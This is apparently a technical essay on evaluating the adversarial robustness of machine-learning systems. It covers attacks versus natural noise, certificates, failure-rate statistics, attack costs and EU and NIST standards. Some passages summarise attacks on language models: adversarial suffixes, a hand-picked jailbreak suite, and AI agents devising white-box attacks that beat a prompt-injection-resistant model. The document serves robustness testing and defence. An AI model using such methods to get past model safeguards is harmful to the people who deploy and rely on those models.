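Suppose attacks on two systems both truly succeed half the time. On the first system's answers, the judge flags 76% of the harmful ones and 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second system's answers, it flags 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the second system appears much less safe. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which judges often mistook one kind of harmless answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models. Testers who check the judge by hand therefore need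 to check it separately on each system's answers.

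## Does resistance to attack predict reliability in ordinary use?

People who buy or regulate an AI system often want to know how frequently it will fail when nobody is attacking it. Attacks can help answer that only if systems that are easier to attack also fail more in ordinary use. The evidence for this link is fairly good for random noise added to images and much weaker for other changes.

### An attack compared with random noise

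Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 inputs and every weight has magnitude *m*. An attack that changes every input by ε in the harmful direction lowers the score by 10,000·ε·*m*. If the direction is instead random for each input, the changes mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of their effect is only 100·ε·*m*.

If the score for some input is 5,000·ε·*m* above the threshold, the attack can flip the answer with half of its budget. Random noise would have to shift the score by 50 standard deviations to flip it, which has a probability below one in 10⁵⁰⁰. The classifier therefore fails the attack test on this input, even though camera noise would practically never cause an error.

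Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for any linear classifier with *d* inputs, a perturbation in a random direction has to be about √*d* times as long as the shortest successful attack to change the classification. They derived a similar result for classifiers whose boundaries between categories curve only slightly, and the image networks they tested fitted it closely. An attacker who can combine only *k* randomly drawn directions needs a perturbation about √(*d*/*k*) times as long as the shortest attack. With 10,000 inputs and 100 random directions, the factor falls from 100 to 10, so a disturbance that only slightly resembles the attack can do far more harm than pure noise.

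Unlike random noise, natural disturbances usually affect many pixels in the same way. If all 10,000 weights were positive, a cloud that dimmed every pixel by ε would lower the score by 10,000·ε·*m*, as much as the attack does. If half of the weights were negative, the same cloud would have no effect. A successful attack therefore predicts natural failures only if some natural disturbance changes the pixels in a similar pattern, and the attack success rate doesn't measure whether one does.

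*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) notes that the features medical classifiers use are not necessarily brittle under blur, compression or changed contrast, even if tiny attacks can disrupt them. Similarly, the robot policy OpenVLA-OFT nearly always failed under an adversarial patch but seldom failed when the lighting changed.

### The argument that attacks and noise expose the same weakness

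Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue for a much closer link. They start from noise strong enough to cause some errors. If a linear classifier gets a share μ of noisy copies of an image wrong, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ per pixel, the nearest error lies at a distance of

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

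from the original image. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If 1% of the copies fail at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a small colour image with 3,072 numbers is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far. Even a low error rate in strong noise thus implies that a small attack will succeed. The classifier with 10,000 weights fits this pattern too, because noise more than 20 times as strong would make it fail 1% of the time.

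Ford and colleagues found that neural networks roughly follow the formula, even though they are not linear. In one test, a network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts an error 0.246 away from the photograph, and an attack found one at 0.189. Both distances are far smaller than the 31.4 between the photograph and a typical noisy copy.

They also use a theorem that applies to any classifier, whatever the shape of its boundaries. If a share μ of the noisy copies fail, and μ is less than half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a failure. So a developer can't make noisy images safe from small attacks without reducing the error rate in noise almost to zero.

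Their training experiments also support the link. Adversarial training made a classifier more accurate on noisy and blurred images, and training on noisy images made classifiers somewhat harder to attack. Several defences that only masked the gradient did not improve accuracy on noisy images, so testing on such images could have exposed them with little effort.

This evidence comes from image classifiers, mostly trained on two public collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the close link is with one kind of noise. If a classifier fails in noise, an attack will probably succeed. A successful attack is weaker evidence of failure in ordinary use, because the classifier will fail at some strength of noise but may never meet noise that strong. In one exception, Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made a digit classifier more resistant to small attacks but no better in noise.

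Ordinary image processing can cause errors that random noise alone doesn't. One of their classifiers, trained on noisy images, was 57% accurate on photographs with severe noise but only 10% accurate on the same photographs after JPEG compression. People can hardly see the difference, and nobody had searched for a change that would cause errors.

### Fog, new photographs and new speakers

A failed attack is evidence only about the inputs it could have produced. Suppose a classifier resists every change of up to 8 points per pixel on a 255-point brightness scale. A thin fog that replaces 5% of each pixel's light with white raises a dark pixel from 50 to about 60, which exceeds that limit. A scan from a new hospital or a sentence in an unfamiliar accent differs from the training examples by much more than that.

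Adversarial training can even worsen performance in such conditions. On images with the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained classifier that Ford and colleagues tested was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) was the largest early test of this question. It evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. One condition was ImageNetV2, a new set of unaltered photographs that other researchers collected by repeating the procedure used to build the original test set. Classifiers were less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original set, though people do about equally well on both.

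Comparing such losses is harder than it seems. A classifier that falls from 80% to 75% loses less than one that falls from 90% to 76%, but the second is still more accurate on the new photographs. Taori and colleagues therefore used 78 ordinary classifiers to predict accuracy on the new set from accuracy on the old one. A classifier's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

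$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies on the old and new sets and β is the prediction. Among classifiers with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of −0.05 with resistance to attacks and 0.24 with resistance to artificial corruptions such as blur and simulated snow. Resistance to attacks was therefore no guide to performance on the new photographs. However, even the main outliers among the more accurate classifiers beat the prediction by only one or two percentage points, so there was little variation for any test to predict.

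Adversarial training did help with one natural change, the small differences between neighbouring video frames. Taori and colleagues took groups of these frames and scored each classifier on the frame it handled worst. Adversarially trained classifiers beat the prediction by an average of 6.7 points on one collection and 4.9 on another. One would expect a benefit here, because the differences between frames resemble the small perturbations used in training. But these classifiers were less accurate to begin with, and ordinary ones still got more of the worst frames right.

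*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) also reports a mixed relationship between resistance to attacks and resistance to changed data. It finds that adversarial perturbations can improve resistance to changed data in specific circumstances, whereas earlier work had described a trade-off between the two.

For speech, *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) treats stability under noise, accents and different recording conditions as separate from resistance to attacks. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024) points out that tests on real recordings may accurately reflect average performance but don't reveal which disturbance causes the errors, because nobody controls or fully knows the sources of noise. It therefore tests speech recognisers with 114 separate perturbations, including environmental echoes, recording equipment faults and adversarial attacks.

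### Recent tests of both kinds on the same systems

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) covers 61 object detectors and 76 segmentation models, which assign a category to every pixel. It tests each model against gradient-based attacks and common corruptions such as snow, blur and JPEG compression, then compares the model's worst results under attack with its worst results under corruption. For detectors, it finds no correlation between resistance to attacks and resistance to corruptions. A detector's ordinary accuracy predicted its resistance to corruptions much better than its resistance to attacks did.

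The result for segmentation is less clear. The text describes the correlation as positive but not strong, while the summary table lists it as strong. Both refer to attacks that limit the perturbation's overall length. When the limit was instead 8/255 per pixel, almost every segmentation model failed completely, so the results can't predict which models will do better elsewhere. The detectors had a similar problem with corruptions, because a few kinds of fog and motion blur brought nearly all of their worst scores close to zero. The lack of correlation for detectors is therefore weak evidence that resistance to attack and reliability in ordinary use are unrelated.

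*Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) found a clearer difference in language models. It tested two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, which start with a blank answer and fill in the words over many steps. Each was paired with an ordinary model of similar size that writes from left to right. The attack used a gradient search to find a suffix of four or eight tokens that would make the models answer trivia questions wrongly. Separately, the researchers added typing errors, missing words and other natural noise under 32 conditions. The table gives the largest loss of accuracy under attack and the average share of accuracy lost to noise.

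| Model | Attack, trivia | Noise, trivia | Noise, school mathematics | Noise, science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA (diffusion) | −2% | 31.9% | 30.6% | 25.2% |
| LLaMA-3 (left to right) | 44% | 40.8% | 47.0% | 35.4% |
| Dream (diffusion) | 5% | 34.5% | 37.4% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (left to right) | 25% | 33.3% | 31.5% | 20.0% |

Both diffusion models resisted the attack much better than the models they were paired with, and LLaDA's accuracy rose slightly under attack. Only LLaDA was also more robust than its counterpart to natural noise. Dream did significantly worse than Qwen2.5 in mathematics, and the differences on the other two tasks could be due to chance. Choosing Dream over Qwen2.5 because of the attack results would therefore have given no extra protection against typing errors.

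The attack may also have failed because it searched poorly. The diffusion models' gradients were large but inconsistent from step to step, and the researchers estimated each one from a single random stage of the writing process. Averaging over many stages, as Athalye and colleagues did against randomised image defences, might make the attack work. Yadav and colleagues claim resistance only to short suffixes of this kind.

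The share of accuracy lost can also mislead someone choosing a model. LLaDA looks more robust than LLaMA-3 on the trivia questions because it lost a smaller share, but it answered only 12.8% of the noisy ones correctly, compared with 32.3% for LLaMA-3. A user who types carelessly would still get more right answers from LLaMA-3.

### Detectors that pass ordinary tests and fail under attack

Programs that detect AI-generated images have the opposite problem. Developers usually test them on resizing, compression, blur and noise, but seldom on attacks. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a detector's scores on the two kinds of test can differ. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random AI-generated image as more likely to be AI-generated than a random real one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

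One study attacked each of seven fake-image detectors with perturbations computed jointly on the other six. With limits of 8/255 to 32/255 per pixel, these transfer attacks lowered the average score by 64.8% to 86.8%. Random noise within the same limits lowered it by only 9.8% to 15.9%, so a developer who tested only with noise would have thought the detectors fairly robust. People who spread fake images have a reason to evade detection, so the attack results matter even if the detectors rarely fail by chance.

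The published version of one detector from 2020 also did poorly on unattacked images. It scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, probably because the images differed from its training images. Eddoubi and colleagues retrained it on images similar to the test images, which raised its score to 0.99, but a transfer attack with a limit of 16/255 still lowered the score to 0.26.

Eddoubi and colleagues released their attacked images as a fixed test for new detectors. They regard failing it as strong evidence that a detector is not robust, but passing it as inconclusive, because an attack designed for that detector might still work. They did not design the perturbations to survive later processing, so a social network that compresses uploaded images might weaken them.

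### Do real attackers behave like this?

Some researchers object that tests with small perturbations don't reflect what real attackers do either. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make changes that people can't notice, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Wind also knocks over signs, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway. Ian Goodfellow, who had helped start this line of research with the fast gradient sign method, co-wrote the paper.

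Gilmer and colleagues propose that testers start from what an attacker has to preserve. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, as long as viewers can still follow the fight. Someone banned from a building can wear any disguise the guards take for a real face. Malware has to keep working, while a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything. None of these attackers has to keep the input within a small distance of a given image.

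*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues from industry cases that attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given defences against adversarial attacks a low priority. It calls for threat models that account for an attacker's costs. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues) adds that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger system, as a sign detector is part of a car.

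The criticism is still current for programs that detect network intrusions. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a program. That is some reason to doubt such attacks are common, though a successful one might leave no evidence.

One reply is that an attacker can find the same weaknesses as a gradient attack without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, and participants in the prompt-injection contest beat every defence by trial and error. A gradient attack can therefore show what a patient attacker might find, even if nobody would use that exact method.

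Another reply, from Carlini and colleagues and from Rando and colleagues, is that robustness requires resistance to small changes. This is convincing for security, because an attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too, and a system that fails under small changes is not secure against an attacker able to find them. The reply is not convincing for reliability without an attacker, since the classifier with 10,000 weights fails the small-change test but almost never fails in noise.

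Testers can also restrict the search to disturbances that could occur in practice. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) does this for a classifier of sensor signals from a particle accelerator. The search accounts for how the signal is processed and how its noise is correlated. A failure counts only if the altered signal is still admissible and the complete program changes its answer. Such a failure is much better evidence about ordinary operation than one that requires an impossible signal.

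### Estimating how probable a failure is

Even a realistic attack doesn't show how often its failures would occur. To estimate that, a tester has to specify how likely each disturbance is. If *Q* is the distribution of disturbances, the probability of failure around an input *x* with the correct answer *y* is

$$p(x)=\Pr_{\delta\sim Q}\big[f(x+\delta)\neq y\big]$$

A system is probabilistically robust at *x* if this probability is below a chosen tolerance, such as one in a million. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents this as a compromise between average-case and worst-case reliability. The system must withstand most perturbations instead of all, because training against the worst case tends to be too conservative. *PRBench* (2025) offers a standard benchmark for probabilistic robustness.

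The simplest method is to draw disturbances at random and count the failures. If none of *N* samples fails, the tester can be 95% confident that the probability of failure is below about 3/*N*. A million samples without a failure support a limit of three in a million, and a limit of one in a billion would take three billion samples. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) stresses that a finite sample can't verify the probability itself, so the result is always a limit with a level of confidence.

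Estimating the probability of rare failures requires a more efficient method than random sampling, and an attack can help. Suppose a linear classifier's answer changes only when its score moves five standard deviations. The probability of failure is then about three in ten million, and a tester would need roughly 600 million random samples to estimate it with a typical error of 8%.

In importance sampling, the tester uses an attack to find the nearest failure and centres the random noise on it. About half of the samples then fail, which greatly overstates the failure rate, so the tester weights each failure by its probability density under the original noise divided by its density under the shifted noise. The average of these weights, counting harmless samples as zero, estimates the true probability of failure. In this example, 1,000 samples are enough for a typical error of 8%. But if a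 system fails in several separate regions and the attack has found only one, the estimate will usually be too low.

A system that is harder to attack can be less reliable in ordinary use, because reliability depends on how often the inputs that cause failures occur. Suppose an attack can defeat one car's camera system with a change of 2/255 but needs a change of 4/255 to defeat another's. The first system fails only on a precise pattern that vibration and glare produce once in a trillion pictures. The second fails under a broad range of glare that occurs once in 10,000 pictures, so it is far less reliable on the road.

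The hardest part is choosing *Q*. Independent noise is easy to simulate, but it leaves out effects such as a cloud dimming every pixel together. A car maker would have to record how often glare, dirt and fog occur where its cars drive, and a hospital would need similar records for its scanners and patients. Such records aren't enough against a real attacker, who can choose a disturbance that *Q* treats as almost impossible.

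## What may be claimed when no attack succeeds?

A successful attack proves that a system can fail, while a failed one proves only that a particular search found nothing.

A failed attack is evidence that a system has no failure within the budget, and the evidence is stronger when the attack is better at finding failures. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that such a failure exists. If an attack that finds existing failures 90% of the time finds nothing, that chance drops to about 9%. With an attack that finds them only 20% of the time, it drops to about 44%. Nobody knows this detection rate for a new system. A tester can measure it on systems with known weaknesses, but the result may not apply to a new defence, which may block this attack and no other. Checking that the attack ran properly rules out some very low detection rates but doesn't establish the actual rate.

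When no attack succeeds, a tester can describe the search and say that it found no failure, but needs a proof to claim that no failure exists. For example, a tester might report that projected gradient descent with 1,000 steps and 20 random starts found no failure on 500 images when each pixel could change by at most 8/255.

### Attacks and proofs as lower and upper limits

Suppose an attack breaks 30 of 100 test inputs, and a verification program certifies 50 of the others. Then at least 30 inputs are vulnerable, and at most 50 are, because the certified ones cannot fail within the budget. The remaining 20 are undecided. A stronger attack might break some of them, or a better verifier might certify some, and either result would narrow the range.

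The same reasoning applies to the distance to the nearest failure. If an attack finds a failing input 0.19 away and a certificate rules out failures for every perturbation up to 0.05, the nearest failure lies between 0.05 and 0.19 away. Researchers could not rank the methods for reconstructing medical scans because they lacked such a certificate.

Both limits must refer to the same system, budget and definition of failure. If an attack breaks an input that the verifier has certified under the same conditions, one of the two programs contains an error. The range of 30 to 50 describes only these 100 inputs. If they are a random sample, the range for all inputs is wider, roughly 21% to 60%, using the 95% confidence interval for each limit.

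### How a program can rule out every attack

One kind of certificate comes from bounding the network's outputs. For the three-number classifier, an attack that changes each number by at most 0.05 can move the score of 0.1 by at most 0.05, so the score stays above zero and no such attack can succeed. For a neural network, the verifier calculates the lowest and highest value each unit can take, using the bounds from each layer to calculate those for the next.

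The bounds are always valid but often too wide. Suppose an input *x* can vary between 0 and 1, one unit computes *x* + 1, another computes *x*, and the output is the first minus the second, which is always 1. A verifier that tracks only the range of each unit bounds the first between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so it bounds the output between 0 and 2. If an output below 0.5 counts as a failure, the verifier can't certify the input. More exact methods track how the units vary together, or split the problem into cases, but they take much longer.

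Another kind of certificate comes from voting over noisy copies, a method called randomised smoothing. The system runs the network on many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. If a share *p* of all possible noisy copies would receive that label, and *p* is more than half, no perturbation shorter than

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result of the vote. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The method works because a short perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the labels of many of them.

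The program estimates *p* from a limited number of copies. If 100 copies all receive the same label, *p* is at least about 97%, with 95% confidence. With σ = 0.25, that certifies a radius of 0.47. If 10,000 copies all receive the same label, the radius is 0.86, so a hundred times as much computation less than doubles it. More noise would enlarge the radius for the same *p*, but it also makes the inputs harder to recognise. The certificate applies to the result of the vote, and the network on its own may be as fragile as before.

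A certificate of either kind covers only the stated budget, so one for small changes to each pixel doesn't cover fog.

### A certificate for robot policies

In *CertVLA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) certify a robot's actions by covering parts of its camera images. They assume that the attacker can put any pattern into one patch of each image, as long as the patch fits inside a square of a known size. The patch could be anywhere in the image, so the system uses a set of masks placed so that at least one hides it completely. For example, masks 75 pixels wide, placed every 38 pixels, can cover any patch up to 38 pixels wide.

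For each decision, the system covers the image with one mask, *i*, and computes an action *Aᵢ*. It then adds each possible second mask *j* and computes the action again. It accepts *Aᵢ* if

$$\max_j \frac{d(A_{i,j},A_i)}{Q_{i,j}+\epsilon}\le\tau$$

*d* measures the difference between two actions, and *Q* is a high value of the difference that this pair of masks causes without an attack. τ is the tolerance, and ϵ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If *Aᵢ* fails, the system tries another first mask.

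One of the second masks must hide the patch, even though the system doesn't know which. The test therefore always compares *Aᵢ* with an action that the patch could not have influenced. If *Aᵢ* is close to all the actions with a second mask, it is close to that one too, whatever the patch looks like.

This takes a lot of computation. With 64 masks, a single decision can need more than 4,000 runs of the policy, and it needs 66 even if the first mask passes. Larger patches also require larger masks or more of them. When Lu and colleagues increased the patch size that the certificate had to cover, both the robot's success rate and the share of certified successes fell.

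They tested the defence on the LIBERO tasks with printed patches and with adversarial textures on objects. In the table, "defended" is the percentage of runs with the defence in which the robot completed the task. "Certified" is the percentage in which it completed the task and every decision passed the test.

| Policy | Patch, defended | Patch, certified | Texture, defended | Texture, certified |
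|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained with masks | 94.00% | 82.50% | 70.25% | 56.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.00% | 94.00% | 78.00% | 76.75% |
| π0 | 83.50% | 61.75% | 84.00% | 62.50% |
| π0.5 | 90.75% | 76.50% | 94.50% | 88.50% |

On a real robot arm, π0.5 completed a pick-and-place task in nine of ten trials without an adversarial patch and four of ten with one. With the defence it completed six of ten, and three of those six were certified. The difference between four and six successes could easily be chance, and a 95% interval for the certified rate of three in ten runs from about 11% to 60%.

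A certificate for an image classifier usually covers every allowed attack on an image, so the share of certified images is a lower limit on accuracy under any such attack. Lu and colleagues instead decide whether to certify each run after seeing how the robot behaved under one particular attack, and the proof covers the actions in the runs that passed. Another patch might make more decisions fail the test, which would lower the certified share. For OpenVLA-OFT, that share was 94% under patches and 76.75% under textures. The 94% therefore does not guarantee that the robot will complete 94% of tasks whatever patch is used.

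It also doesn't prove that the robot will finish its task. If the masks hide the cup the robot has to pick up, all the masked images may lead to the same useless action. Small tolerated differences can also add up over many decisions. Lu and colleagues prove success only by assuming that every run whose actions stay this close to patch-free ones completes the task. Their experiments on how well the policies work with masks support this assumption but don't prove it.

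The certificate's budget is a patch size in pixels, and a printed patch looks twice as wide when the camera is half as far away. A patch that fits within the limit at the start of a task can therefore exceed it as the hand approaches. The certificate also doesn't cover two separate patches that don't fit within one square, a moved camera, or a garbled instruction.

### No failures in *n* attempts

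Testers sometimes report that a system withstood several hundred attacks and infer an upper limit on its failure rate. They rely on the earlier rule that *n* random trials without a failure put the rate below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The rule works because a system that fails on a share *p* of random inputs passes all *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

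The rule assumes random trials, so it does not apply to attacks chosen by a person or a search program. On the stepped classifier from the discussion of gradient masking, for example, 1,000 runs of projected gradient descent from the original input all fail, but each run repeats the same attempt. The rule would give a limit of 0.3% on the success rate, although a quarter of random guesses succeed.

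Using many different attacks doesn't solve the problem. Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026), in *AVISE*, built a jailbreak test for language models from 25 attacks that they picked by hand from a published set of 560. If a model resisted all 25, the rule would give a limit of 12%. That limit would not hold even for the other 535, because the 25 are not a random sample of them. With 25 attacks drawn at random, it would hold for the set of 560, but not for attacks that nobody had yet written. (All nine models they tested were vulnerable to some degree.)

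Lempinen and colleagues recommend running each test several times, because a language model's answers vary. Repeating the tests gives a better estimate of how often the 25 tested attacks work, but it doesn't show whether other attacks would. A real attacker also doesn't choose attacks at random, and can keep reusing a wording that works even if only one in a million does.

The rule does apply when the tester controls the randomness. If 300 independent random starts of the same search find no failure, we can be 95% confident that another start has at most about a 1% chance of finding one, though this bound applies only to that search. The rule also applies to the noisy copies in randomised smoothing, because the program draws the noise.

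Lu and colleagues separate these two kinds of claim. They set the tolerance τ using a statistical guarantee about how often unattacked runs will pass the test. That guarantee assumes that new runs and calibration runs behave as if drawn at random from the same source, and an attacker can break this assumption. Their proof about patches doesn't need it, because the proof holds for every pattern the attacker could choose.

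### The cost of the cheapest known attack

When a proof isn't feasible, testers can report the resources a successful attack requires, as Tseng and colleagues did with computation for Go programs. Depending on the system, these might be queries, hours of expert work or money. This is more informative than saying only that a system can be broken, because an attack that costs a million dollars threatens fewer systems than one that costs ten dollars.

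As in Go, this figure is an upper limit on the true cost. The first success can cost far more or less than later ones. If a search costs $10,000 and the resulting attack works 1,000 times, each use costs $10 on average.

AI agents are making standard attacks cheap to run. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) gave three language models a written specification for auditing programs that predict breast cancer or deaths in intensive care, and the models had to write all the code themselves. The audit included the fast gradient sign method, a search for the boundary between categories, a test of whether the program reveals whose records it was trained on, and a check of its stated probabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed all 18 of its runs correctly for a total of $12, and GPT-4.1 did the same for $8. The older GPT-4o completed 11 of 18 for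 $27.

So a hospital could run such an audit for less than a dollar. But these attacks are known and fairly weak, and the agents followed instructions instead of adapting them to a defence. The experiment measured the cost of running a test, which can be far below the cost of finding a new weakness.

Agents can also invent stronger attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), they developed white-box algorithms for attacking language models, which outperformed more than 30 existing algorithms. Against one open safety model, the existing algorithms succeeded on at most 50% of the test requests, and the new ones on up to 80%. A developer who had tried only the existing algorithms would have underestimated how vulnerable the model was. Some algorithms that the agents developed on unrelated models also worked well against a model trained to resist prompt injection.

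A claim that no attack succeeded, or that the easiest successful one takes a certain amount of effort, therefore needs a date and a list of the attacks tried, because attackers change even when the system doesn't. *Claudini* proposes automated research of this kind as the minimum standard for testing a defence. That would make tests stronger, but an AI agent's failure to find an attack still wouldn't prove that none exists. New attacks don't invalidate a correct proof, although it stops applying if the developer changes the system.

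### What laws and standards require

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, which include some biometric systems and some AI in medical devices, to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Paragraph 4 requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise in their surroundings. Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks and requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes natural changes in the data from deliberate attacks.

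Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify how strong an attack a system must withstand, whether in terms of the attacker's budget, number of attempts or level of access. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require them to declare an attack success rate.

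As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, including large language models.

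One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

The standard for paragraph 5 is still a draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, which the European standards bodies published for comment in May 2026. It has sections on choosing relevant attacks, the attacker's assumed knowledge, and acceptance criteria. A minimum attack strength would belong in these sections, but the draft's free preview doesn't give one. According to its introduction, the measures do not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. The draft also cites ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard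 on AI security that was also still a draft at the time.

The main reference in the United States is the NIST classification of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues, which NIST (2026) listed among its current AI security work in January. NIST describes it as voluntary guidance. It provides common terms for future standards but sets no minimum attack strength or pass mark.

Another standards document, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI*, is more specific and describes individual attacks by name. But an attack's name doesn't determine its strength, as the different versions of APGD in AttackBench showed. Cinà and colleagues warn that a certification based on a flawed test may itself be invalid. A useful requirement would also have to specify the version, the budget and the number of steps or queries, and someone would have to update it as attacks improve. The European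 draft's section on when in a system's life a provider must test could also require new tests when stronger attacks appear.
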